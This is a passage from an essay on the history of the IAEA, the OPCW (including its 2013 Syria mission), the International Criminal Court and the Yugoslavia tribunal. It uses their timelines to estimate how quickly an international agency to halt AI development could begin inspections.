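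The United States had proposed the IAEA, but seriously weakened it in November 1958 by signing an agreement that let Euratom, the nuclear body of six Western European countries, inspect American nuclear supplies to those countries. Washington wanted to strengthen Western Europe against the Soviet Union, and Euratom already had a working inspection system while the IAEA had none. The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly twenty years. It also gave Moscow less reason to support the agency, because Moscow most wanted inspectors to watch the nuclear industry of West Germany, a Euratom member.

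Japan and Canada deliberately broke the deadlock. Canada in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the IAEA to apply safeguards to it. The board approved special rules for that one reactor in January 1959. It approved general rules two years later, on 31 January 1961, but they covered only reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which were mostly research reactors. That June, the board added rules for inspectors. A government could refuse any individual inspector, had to receive at least a week's notice, and could choose the route by which inspectors entered the country.

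The IAEA carried out its first inspection in Norway in 1962, checking the design of a research reactor that produced practically no power. This was eight to nine years after Eisenhower's speech and about sixteen years after Baruch's. The inspection is the better marker for comparison with an AI halt agency, though one could date the IAEA's first operations to 1958, when it was already arranging fellowships and technical help.

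Safeguards expanded faster once the Soviet Union began to support them. In June 1963 its delegate surprised the board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Some attribute the change to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, or to regret over Soviet help for China's bomb. Fischer believes the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Within five years the board had extended the rules to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. In mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors; by mid-1970 it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. American pressure also helped, because many countries depended on the United States for nuclear supplies and it now insisted that they accept IAEA inspection.

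### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

These agreements covered particular plants and shipments, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and build another out of inspectors' sight. Ireland proposed a broader treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. States approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970, more than eleven years after the Irish proposal.

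The treaty imposed much more on most countries than the IAEA's statute had. Every member had to renounce nuclear explosives and place all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, except the five recognised nuclear powers, which kept their weapons. This was nearly the reverse of Baruch's proposal, since the countries with the most dangerous programmes escaped the main restrictions. It was also the version that both superpowers could support. India stayed out of the treaty and set off a nuclear device in 1974, after which the main nuclear exporters tightened their export controls.

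The agency still had to work out what inspecting a whole country would involve. A committee open to all member states first met in June 1970 and finished a model agreement in nine months. Strict deadlines in the treaty and nearly a decade of experience with single plants helped it move quickly. The model limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities, but allowed "special inspections" elsewhere if the agency had reason to think a state's information was inadequate.

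Even after the model was agreed, inspections in the countries with the largest industries had to wait for further agreements. The Euratom members and Japan refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what it would require of them. They wanted, and largely got, a system in which the IAEA worked alongside their own inspectors. The agency's negotiators accepted this to secure ratification but justified it on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". The agreements with Euratom and Japan entered into force in February and December 1977, about seven years after the treaty itself.

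The nuclear powers were even slower to accept inspections. The United States let the agency practise inspections at a few of its reactors in 1962, but a Soviet agreement to open some civilian plants entered into force only in June 1985, and a Chinese one in 1989. MIRI's smaller design would need the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors at the outset, whereas the leading nuclear powers accepted inspections last, and only at plants they chose.

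### Iraq, North Korea and the protocol of 1997

Iraq's safeguards agreement dated from 1972. From about 1981 Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, while IAEA inspectors came twice a year to check the material it had declared. Important parts of the work took place behind a high earth bank at the same research centre the inspectors visited. The inspectors followed their rules and were right that Iraq had not diverted any significant amount of declared material, but following those rules did not lead them to the secret programme.

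The programme came to light after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council told the IAEA to find and eliminate Iraq's nuclear weapons capability. The agency began its first inspection under this mandate six weeks later, on 15 May. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy documents and take samples. Iraq still obstructed them, and in September it held inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to hand over documents they had found. By the end of October, inspectors had carried out seven inspections and uncovered three separate efforts to enrich uranium. The head of a parallel UN commission estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapons designers who studied the documents in 1992 thought a bomb was at least three years away.

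Six weeks is by far the shortest interval in the IAEA's history, but it is weak evidence that an inspectorate can start almost at once. The agency was already 33 years old and had trained staff, the United States told it where to look, and Iraq had just lost a war. Neither the United States nor China is likely to be in Iraq's position.

North Korea tested whether the agency could enforce inspections without a war. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but brought one into force only in April 1992. The agency's analysts soon found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two buildings that looked like hidden waste stores. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. The right to inspect an undeclared site had formally existed since 1971, but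 the agency had never tried to use it. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the Security Council responded by asking it to comply.

The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), in a review of a recent history of the IAEA, says the agency has no means of stopping such states and no authority to punish them. It can impose minor penalties, though. In June 1994 its board cut off technical aid to North Korea, which gave notice three days later that it was leaving the agency. That October, a deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plants but delayed access to the two suspect buildings for at least five years.

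Both cases led the agency to start collecting environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work, and accepting intelligence from governments. Some changes to its methods needed new legal authority, so it drafted a protocol to its existing agreements. The protocol would require states to report more of their nuclear activities and trade, and would give inspectors access to more places. The board approved the text in May 1997, six years after the first postwar inspection in Iraq, and each state could then decide whether to accept it.

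## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its work in Syria in 2013

When the IAEA asked its members for wider access in the 1990s, it could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already went further. The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that they comply.

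The OPCW resembles an AI halt agency more closely than the IAEA does, because its rules bind the strongest states as well as the weakest and its inspectors visit private companies. Its first inspection took place almost 29 years after chemical weapons went onto a conference agenda. But in 2013 it had inspectors in Syria within six weeks of a chemical attack near Damascus.

### Twenty-four years to agree a text

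The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Several major powers also reserved the right to use them against anyone who used them first, and the protocol had no means of checking an alleged attack, as SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) explains. A treaty to abolish the weapons altogether went through these stages:

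| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons join the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference | 15 August 1968 | – |
| The conference sets up a working group | 17 March 1980 | 11 years 7 months |
| The United States presents a draft treaty | 18 April 1984 | 4 years 1 month |
| Adoption | 3 September 1992 | 8 years 5 months |
| Signature | 13 January 1993 | 4 months |
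| 65th ratification | 31 October 1996 | 3 years 10 months |
| Entry into force | 29 April 1997 | 6 months |
| First inspections | June 1997 | 1 month |

The first three dates come from *CWC Timeline*, a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Experts still disagree about how long the talks lasted. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 12 years of negotiations. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), a former British arms control official, counts about twenty, starting from 1972.

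The proposal date used here is April 1984, when the United States offered a draft treaty, because the final treaty kept much of that draft's structure. The organisation began operating just over 13 years later. One could argue for 1976, when the United Kingdom offered a draft with strong verification, which would make the gap about 21 years.

The conference first produced a treaty banning biological weapons. In 1968 the United Kingdom suggested dealing with these separately from chemical weapons, and the treaty was open for signature by April 1972, less than four years after the subject reached the agenda. Agreement was easier partly because many governments thought biological weapons had little military use, and the United States had already renounced its own. The treaty also provided for no inspectors, which governments considered acceptable at the time, but they later found it hard to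 follow up suspected violations.

Chemical weapons were a proven part of the superpowers' arsenals. At the end of the Cold War the Soviet Union still had 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States 29,000, according to Ian Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*. Kenyon was deputy leader of the British disarmament delegation in Geneva for the last four years of the talks and then ran the secretariat that prepared the OPCW. He identifies on-site inspection as the main obstacle in the 1970s. Western governments insisted on it, the Soviet bloc rejected it completely, and the non-aligned states proposed relying on each state's declaration of what it had.

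The conference's procedures slowed the talks. Its forty members had to decide everything by consensus and met for only about six months a year. Until 1980 they discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings. In 1984 they told a committee to negotiate the whole treaty "except for its final drafting". Most members soon wanted to remove that exception, but it was still there six years later, mainly because the United States opposed the change without publicly giving a reason. These details come from *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide that the UN research institute UNIDIR published during the talks.

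American and Soviet officials held separate talks from 1976 to 1980. They failed to produce the joint draft they had promised, but they agreed on several elements of the eventual treaty, including declarations, a technical secretariat and a ten-year period for destroying stocks. They also agreed on challenge inspections, though only voluntary ones.

In March 1984 the UN confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agents in the Iran-Iraq war. Vice-President George Bush presented the American draft treaty the following month. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it became the basis of a "rolling text" that the committee updated every year, with disputed passages in brackets.

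### Inspectors and secrets

Soviet officials had long described Western inspection proposals as a pretext for spying, but in February 1984 they agreed that inspectors could verify the destruction of stocks. On 6 August 1987 their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also accepted challenge inspections that a state would have no right to refuse.

Western governments then had to decide whether to accept such inspections themselves. The American draft had allowed them only at sites a government owned or controlled. Private factories can make chemical weapons too, so negotiators came to think that inspectors needed access to any place at any time. A review in Washington found that such access could expose military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States, for example, had only just revealed its stealth aircraft after years of secret development.

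The British tested a compromise in six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites and proposed it in 1990 as "managed access". The host country may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. It can also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals covered by the treaty. This did not satisfy the critics, and in 1991 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan proposed further protection for the inspected site. In the treaty as adopted, the host makes the final decision on the boundary of the inspection area and must bring the inspectors to it within 36 hours of their landing.

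Any OPCW member can request a challenge inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In MIRI's two-member design for an AI agency, by contrast, either founder can block an inspection. Managed access would also be hard to copy for AI, because an inspector can find traces of nerve agent in a room where all the computers are off, but cannot tell what AI models those computers had been training.

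Chemical companies had their own secrets to protect, and the negotiators met informally with the companies' trade associations. In February 1989, the United States held a trial inspection at a private American plant, and the Soviet Union and others later did the same at their own plants. Australia hosted a large conference of governments and industry in September 1989. The treaty lets most plants report their output in wide ranges, and it has an annex on confidential information.

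Industry leaders supported the treaty early on because they did not want the public to associate them with chemical weapons. They had fairly little revenue to lose, since they made their money from other products. An AI halt would forbid the systems that the leading AI companies are trying to build, so those companies would have much more reason to fight it.

### What ended the deadlock

Walker partly credits the end of the Cold War for the treaty, while SIPRI says the threat of chemical warfare in the Gulf War enabled negotiators to reach final agreement. Both explanations have some merit, but they account for different concessions.

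The main Soviet concession came in 1987, more than three years before the Gulf War. Relations with Washington were improving, and in 1989 the two governments agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 they signed an agreement to stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The agreement encouraged the wider talks, but it also gave the superpowers less need for a global treaty, since it was already reducing the arsenal each feared most.

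The United States, like France, had wanted to keep a small stock of chemical weapons for retaliation until every country that had them joined the treaty. The war helped to change the American position. In early 1991 American and allied troops faced an Iraqi army that had used chemical weapons only a few years earlier. Iraq did not use them this time, but in May 1991 Bush, by then president, announced that the United States would give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and destroy all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also called for a target date for finishing the talks.

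The last stage of the negotiations depended on a determined chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany. On 22 June 1992 he released a complete draft treaty, in which he had filled the remaining gaps with his own compromises. The United States accepted it a month later, and the conference sent a final version to the UN on 3 September, less than eleven weeks after his draft. Some of the hardest bargaining was about who would sit on the OPCW's council. The Western group agreed only after working out which of its members would hold which seats for the next 16 years. The Asian states were still arguing on the last day of the session and did not settle their first list of council members until 1997.

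### The wait for ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it at a three-day meeting. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The two years were meant for preparation. The treaty could have been in force by January 1995, but it took 27 months longer.

This rule counted states regardless of whether they had chemical weapons. When Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, on 31 October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. The treaty was therefore due to enter into force in April 1997 even if the two countries with the largest stockpiles stayed out. Under a similar rule, a treaty to halt AI could enter into force even if neither the United States nor China had agreed to stop.

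President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 November 1993, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. His administration won the Senate's consent only after a long fight. Hungary's ratification set a deadline for the United States, because a country that had not ratified by the time the treaty entered into force would have no vote in the OPCW's first decisions, and its citizens could not work there. The Senate attached conditions to its consent, including one requiring the OPCW to have an internal audit office. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty entered into force and 41 months after the Senate received it.

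Russia missed the deadline and ratified in November 1997. Iran and Pakistan were also late. All three countries had supplied senior staff for the preparations, and six of these people, including the head of a division, had to step down when the OPCW opened.

An American delay would have done much more damage, because the OPCW's trained inspectors would have had very little to inspect. In 1997 they spent 77 per cent of their working days in the United States, mostly watching the destruction of weapons.

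### Four years of preparation in The Hague

The signatories created a Preparatory Commission in Paris on the first day of signing, and it met in The Hague less than four weeks later. It had far more time than it needed for some of its work, but too little for the rest.

The OPCW's Preparatory Commission divided its work into two phases to avoid paying inspectors to wait for a treaty that might not take effect for years. In the first phase, a secretariat of up to 123 people wrote procedures, designed computer systems and tested equipment. Most hiring and training would begin only after the 65th ratification, which would bring the treaty into force 180 days later. According to the commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), authorised posts rose to 229 in the second phase. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors started a course planned to last six months. By April the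 commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment and opened a laboratory. It budgeted 115.5 million Dutch guilders for its regular work and another 30.4 million for the final phase.

But it also made every decision by consensus, and after more than four years its final report contained 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues. Members had not even agreed on the staff regulations, or on the concentration of listed chemicals below which a factory did not have to report a mixture. Negotiations with the Dutch authorities over a permanent building took three years. The OPCW had to open in temporary offices, some of them sublet from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

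The preparations allowed the OPCW to start work quickly. The first conference of member states opened on 6 May 1997 and approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already made, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. Inspection missions began on 1 June, 33 days after the treaty entered into force. By the end of the year, inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998).

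The IAEA's members wrote their inspection rules only after the agency existed, and it took more than four years to carry out its first inspection. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention put the inspection rules in the treaty itself, whose text and annexes ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW could therefore start work as soon as it opened, but its members had already spent many years working out the details. The IAEA was faster overall, taking eight to nine years from proposal to first inspection, compared with thirteen for the OPCW.

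Governments were less ready than the inspectors. Only 31 of the 87 states required to submit a declaration within 30 days did so, and many declarations were incomplete. The United States reported its weapons promptly but was slow to pass the law it needed to collect data from private companies. Kenyon, writing in 2000, expected the first American industry declarations that April, three years after the treaty took effect. Other countries resented that inspectors visited their factories but not those of their American competitors.

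### Syria, August 2013 to June 2014

Syria had stayed out of the convention and had a large chemical arsenal when its civil war began. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad, which Russia supported. Three and a half weeks after the attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons instead.

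| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | Chemical attack in Ghouta | 0 |
| 14 September | The United States and Russia agree a framework, and Syria joins the convention | 24 |
| 27 September | The OPCW's council sets a timetable, and the UN Security Council endorses it | 37 |
| 1 October | Inspectors are in Damascus | 41 |
| 31 October | Syria has destroyed its declared production and filling equipment | 71 |
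| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria | 306 |

The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which required Syria to let inspectors into any site immediately and to eliminate its weapons by mid-2014. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013). The council promised to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria failed to comply. But the resolution itself did not authorise any coercion, as Russia's foreign minister pointed out, so the council would have to vote again, and Russia could use its veto.

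Inspectors had started work in Damascus by 1 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, which the two organizations formally set up two weeks later. The production equipment was destroyed on schedule, but moving the chemicals through a country at war took longer than planned, and the last shipment left four and a half months after the target date of 6 February 2014. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's director-general, told reporters that workers had loaded it onto a Danish ship at the port of Latakia (Üzümcü, 2014, *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria*). The OPCW's timetable had called for the chemicals to be completely eliminated by the end of June. They were out of Syria a week before then, but other countries still had to destroy much of the material.

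### What an existing organization made unnecessary

The 41 days between the attack and the inspectors' arrival in Syria are hard to compare with the 13 years it took to build the OPCW, because so much of the work had been done before the attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 16 years when Syria joined, so governments did not have to negotiate a text or wait for other countries to ratify it. The convention normally binds a new member after 30 days, but Syria agreed to apply it provisionally from the start. Inspectors were at work almost two weeks before the convention became legally binding on Syria on 14 October.

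The OPCW already had inspectors, laboratories, equipment and tested procedures. Its council also let it rehire people whose contracts had recently ended, which only an organization with former inspectors can do. The Security Council gave the inspectors legal protection by granting them the privileges and immunities already set out in the convention.

The convention alone would not have been enough, because it forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, and other countries had to take Syria's away. The Security Council therefore authorised states to acquire, transport and destroy them. It also required Syria to give inspectors much wider access than managed access allows. The OPCW's council stated that its own decision set no precedent, presumably because few of its members would have wanted the same treatment.

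No organization could have supplied the political deal in advance. It took 24 days, but the United States and Russia were agreeing to disarm another country. Syria was weak, faced a threat of attack and depended on Russia, which helped write the plan. An AI halt would require the United States and China to accept limits on their own companies.

As in Iraq in 1991, an established inspectorate took on an emergency job within weeks. This is a reason to create even a modest AI agency before governments agree on a halt, since it could train inspectors and test its methods while its powers were still limited.

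### The weapons Syria did not declare

When the last shipment left, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria announced that all the declared chemicals had been removed or destroyed. This covered only what Syria had declared, and Syrian forces used chemical weapons again in the following years. A new OPCW team found the government responsible for several attacks. Walker calls Syria's persistent use of the weapons an existential threat to the convention's integrity, and accuses Russia of undermining the OPCW's work in order to protect Syria, its ally.

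Some of the weapons missing from the declaration were found after Assad lost power in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions and extensive documents in Syria, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the inspectors were working with Syria's interim authorities and that the OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly update of 26 May.

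The 2013 mission removed a large arsenal quickly, but it did not disarm Syria completely. Inspectors had the right to enter any site, but they could use it only if they knew where to go. The same weakness would be more serious in an AI agreement. Some of Syria's undeclared rockets sat unused for more than a decade, whereas an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in less than two weeks.

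The new government has been much more cooperative. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under renewed inspection, the first such destruction since 2014. In November the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency.

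## The International Criminal Court and the Yugoslavia tribunal

In 2013, the UN Security Council gave an existing organization extra powers in Syria. Twenty years earlier, it had created a new one, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), to try people for atrocities in the wars there. The Council passed the resolution founding the tribunal 92 days after deciding in principle to create it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) does similar work in the same city, The Hague, but governments created it by treaty. Its first trial opened almost twenty years after the proposal that led to the court's creation.

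| Stage | Yugoslavia tribunal | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 1993 (decision in principle) | June 1989 (Trinidad and Tobago's proposal) |
| Adoption of the statute | 25 May 1993 | 17 July 1998 |
| Statute takes effect | 25 May 1993 | 1 July 2002 |
| Judges take office | November 1993 | March 2003 |
| First suspect in custody | April 1995 | March 2006 |
| First trial opens | May 1996 | January 2009 |
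| First verdict after a full trial | May 1997 | March 2012 |

If operations begin with the first trial, the tribunal took three years and two months to start operating, and the ICC took nineteen years and seven months. Ratification, which the tribunal skipped, explains only about four years of the difference. Nearly nine years of the difference came before the ICC had an agreed statute, and more than three and a half came after the statute took effect.

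### Drafts from the 1950s

Governments adopted a convention to create an international criminal court in 1937, but no state ratified it. On 9 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention and asked the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to study whether a court to try people for genocide was desirable and possible. The commission concluded that it was both. A committee wrote a draft statute by 1951 and revised it in 1953, according to JURIST's *The Rome Statute*, but the Assembly then shelved the subject.

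Philippe Kirsch, a Canadian diplomat, chaired the main committee at the Rome conference of 1998. *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century*, a later lecture he wrote with Oosterveld, a colleague from the Canadian delegation, gives three reasons for the long pause. Governments assumed the court would try people for aggression, but the major powers could not agree on what aggression was. Those powers also distrusted each other too much to give up any control. And many wars of the period were in effect wars between them, so a court that tried crimes in those wars would have seemed to be trying the major powers themselves.

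The lack of an agreed definition of aggression was probably the least important of these. The General Assembly agreed on one in 1974, but another fifteen years passed before a government revived the proposal for a court. The Rome conference later adopted the court's statute without defining aggression.

Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court in June 1989, partly to get help against drug trafficking, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC history*. The ICC cannot try drug trafficking cases, so one could argue that the proposal was for a different institution. But 1989 is a better starting point than 1948, because work continued from then on without a long break. Counting from 1948 would make the wait for a first trial sixty years.

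The work was still slow. The Assembly took until November 1992 to ask the commission for a draft statute, which the commission delivered in 1994. Many governments then wanted more preparation before a conference, so one committee met in 1995 and another held six sessions between 1996 and 1998.

Kirsch and Oosterveld think the Yugoslavia tribunal and a similar one for Rwanda gave these talks new energy. The tribunals provided a working model and showed that governments were now willing to prosecute such crimes. Some governments also disliked the Security Council choosing which wars got a tribunal, and this increased support for a permanent court.

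### Five weeks in Rome

The Rome conference opened on 15 June 1998. Its hardest question was whose consent the court would need before it could try someone. Proposals ranged from jurisdiction everywhere, which Germany wanted, to requiring the consent of the accused person's own country, which the United States wanted (Kirsch and Holmes 1999, *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court*).

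Suppose a soldier from country A commits a war crime in country B. The German proposal would have let the court try the soldier even if neither country had joined, while the American one would have required A's agreement. The conference decided that either country's consent is enough, and that a country consents by joining. The court can therefore try an American soldier for a crime in a member country, although the United States is not a member.

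The officers of the main committee put together a final package that postponed or avoided several other disputes. It listed aggression as a crime but barred the court from trying anyone for it until members agreed on a definition. It let a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Some states would not accept a ban on chemical and biological weapons that left out nuclear ones, so the list of prohibited weapons included none of the three.

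On the last day, India tried to add nuclear weapons to the list and remove the Security Council's role in the court. Delegates voted 114 to 16 not to consider these amendments. They also voted 113 to 17 to dismiss an American amendment that would have required the consent of the accused person's country whenever the accused was a state official or agent. China was the only other permanent member of the Security Council to support the American amendment.

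The conference adopted the statute that night by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. According to Common Ground, a radio programme that recorded the scene, applause broke out in the hall at 10.49 p.m. *The Birth of the International Criminal Court* explains that there is no official list of how each country voted because the United States had asked for an unrecorded vote. But the United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against the statute.

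The chemical weapons negotiators had needed consensus, so every government had a veto. In Rome the majority could outvote the United States, and the conference finished on time. Kirsch and Oosterveld defend the result as a compromise between a weak court that nobody would oppose and a strong one that only a few "virtuous states" would join. They have an interest in defending the compromise because they helped to write it, but it attracted wide support, and 139 states had signed by the end of 2000.

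### Sixty ratifications, without the largest powers

The statute needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court*. By March 2000, almost two years after the conference, it had seven. Many governments first had to change their own laws, and some had to amend their constitutions. The usual obstacles were the immunity of heads of state, bans on handing over citizens for trial abroad, and limits on the length of prison sentences.

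Immediately after the Rome conference, people commonly predicted that ratification would take ten or fifteen years. By early July 2001 there were 36 ratifications, and Kirsch and Oosterveld reported that year that even pessimists expected to wait only three more years. The number passed sixty in April 2002. The statute entered into force on 1 July 2002 (United Nations conference records, 2002), just under four years after its adoption.

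During the wait, a preparatory commission met its 30 June 2000 deadline for agreeing on the court's rules of procedure and on detailed definitions of the crimes. It worked by consensus, as did the OPCW's preparatory commission, which had finished much less of its list of tasks.

The ICC had no suspect in custody until March 2006, when the Congolese authorities handed over Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader. The delay was partly because the court could try only crimes committed after its statute took effect, so its first prosecutor started with no evidence and no cases. The judges convicted Lubanga in 2012 of recruiting child soldiers and using them in combat.

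The United States signed the statute on the last possible day, 31 December 2000, but announced in May 2002 that it would not ratify. Russia signed but never ratified, and China did not sign. The court can work without them because it can try a Congolese militia leader without American or Chinese approval. An AI halt would depend much more on the United States and China taking part, since they have the most AI development to stop.

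### Creating a court by resolution

By ratifying the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council impose measures once it finds a threat to international peace. National legislatures do not have to approve each measure, because their countries consented when they joined the UN.

The Council decided on 22 February 1993 that there should be a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but not how to create it. It asked the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for proposals within sixty days. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 2 of Security Council Resolution 808* (1993) came out on 3 May, ten days late. In it, Boutros-Ghali accepted that a treaty was the normal method and would allow the issues to be examined more carefully, but said it would take considerable time and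 the countries that most needed to join might refuse. He also advised against letting the General Assembly draft or review the statute, because this would take too long. He therefore recommended creating the tribunal by a decision under Chapter VII, and included a complete statute in the report.

UN lawyers could write the statute in ten weeks partly because they could draw on drafts that the General Assembly had shelved in the 1950s and on suggestions from about thirty governments. They also confined the tribunal to one region and to crimes that were already beyond doubt illegal under international law, so the Council did not have to make new law or determine which treaties each Yugoslav state had joined. The drafters of an AI halt would have no such body of law to apply, and would have to negotiate the prohibitions as well as the agency.

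The UN Security Council adopted the tribunal's statute unanimously on 25 May 1993. Its *Resolution 827* (1993) ordered all states to cooperate with the tribunal and to change their own laws where necessary. Spain wanted some improvements to the statute but accepted it as it stood, because a long debate would have caused delay.

### The limits set by the veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. All five voted for the Yugoslavia tribunal, but China had serious doubts about creating it by resolution. According to the UN Security Council record of the meeting, China's delegate said that states should create such a tribunal by treaty, with ratification by their legislatures. China voted in favour because of the urgency and special circumstances, and insisted that the decision set no precedent. That position would matter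 if anyone asked the Council to create an AI halt agency. Brazil, which had no veto, also said it would have preferred a treaty.

Less than eighteen months later, the Council used the same method to create a tribunal for Rwanda. China abstained, which does not count as a veto. Rwanda, which had a seat on the Council at the time, voted against the tribunal but could not block it.

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a proposed tribunal, as Russia did in July 2015 with one for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Kirsch and Oosterveld observe that the tribunals created since the Second World War had largely sheltered the major powers and their citizens from prosecution. The Council can move quickly when all five permanent members either want a new body or do not object to it, but it cannot impose one on any of them.

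The same limit applies when the Council uses the ICC. The Council can refer a country to the court even if that country never joined. On 26 February 2011 it made its first unanimous referral, of Libya, less than two weeks after an uprising began there, according to a chronology on the ICTY website. All five permanent members voted for the referral, although three of them had not joined the ICC. The court issued a warrant for the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, four months later. In May 2014, while ships were still collecting Syria's declared chemicals, Russia and China vetoed a similar referral of Syria.

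Under the 1994 draft, the ICC could not have taken up a matter that the Security Council was already dealing with. The Rome negotiators changed this so that a case goes ahead unless the Council passes a resolution to delay it. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to keep a case going. The OPCW's challenge inspections similarly go ahead by default.

### A court without a prosecutor

The Yugoslavia tribunal was legally established in May 1993 but could do very little for more than a year. When its eleven judges took office on 17 November, they had one meeting room and three other rooms, on loan in another court's building. They had no permanent staff, only two borrowed lawyers and four secretaries on short contracts. The UN had authorised the judges' pay only until the end of December. These details come from the tribunal's first annual report, *Report of the International Tribunal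 for the Prosecution of Persons Responsible* (ICTY, 1994).

The Security Council can create a tribunal, but the General Assembly controls the UN's budget. In December 1993 the Assembly provided $5.6 million to cover six months. The tribunal therefore could not sign a lease, buy the equipment it needed for investigations or offer experienced staff more than a short contract. It signed a four-year lease only in July 1994, after the Assembly had provided another $5.4 million and allowed it to make longer commitments.

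Finding a prosecutor took even longer. In October 1993 the Council appointed Ramón Escovar-Salom, Venezuela's public prosecutor, who could not start until February and then withdrew. The Council then appointed Richard Goldstone of South Africa on 8 July 1994, more than thirteen months after it created the tribunal.

In the meantime, the judges wrote 125 rules of procedure and evidence by February 1994, compared with eleven at Nuremberg and nine at Tokyo. Unlike the ICC's first prosecutor, the tribunal's prosecutor also inherited a large collection of evidence from a commission of experts. The Council had asked for this commission in October 1992, before deciding on a tribunal, to examine reports of atrocities. In Resolution 827, the Council told it to keep working until there was a prosecutor. Like WHO's Interim Commission, it did part of the permanent body's job early.

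A judge confirmed the first indictment on 4 November 1994. Four days later the tribunal asked Germany to hand over Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom German police had arrested. Germany was willing and had a binding duty to cooperate, but its parliament had to pass a law first. Tadić reached The Hague on 24 April 1995, five and a half months after the request, according to the ICTY's *Report of the International Tribunal for the Prosecution of Persons Responsible* (1995). A Chapter VII resolution removes the need to ratify a treaty, but countries may still need new laws to carry it out. An order to switch off privately owned data centres could easily face the same delay.

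Tadić's lawyers then argued that the Security Council had no right to create a court. The trial judges ruled in August 1995 that they had no power to review the Council's decision. The appeal judges decided in October that they did have that power, but found the tribunal lawful. The trial opened on 7 May 1996.

### Waiting for arrests

By August 1995 the tribunal had more than 200 staff and had indicted 46 people, but it held only one of them. It had no police and depended on governments to make arrests, and the war was still going on. When Tadić's trial opened, the tribunal had four suspects in custody and prosecutors had a list of 57, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *War Crimes Trials Begin*. The tribunal acknowledges in its history, *The Fugitives*, that the number still at large threatened to undermine much of its work.

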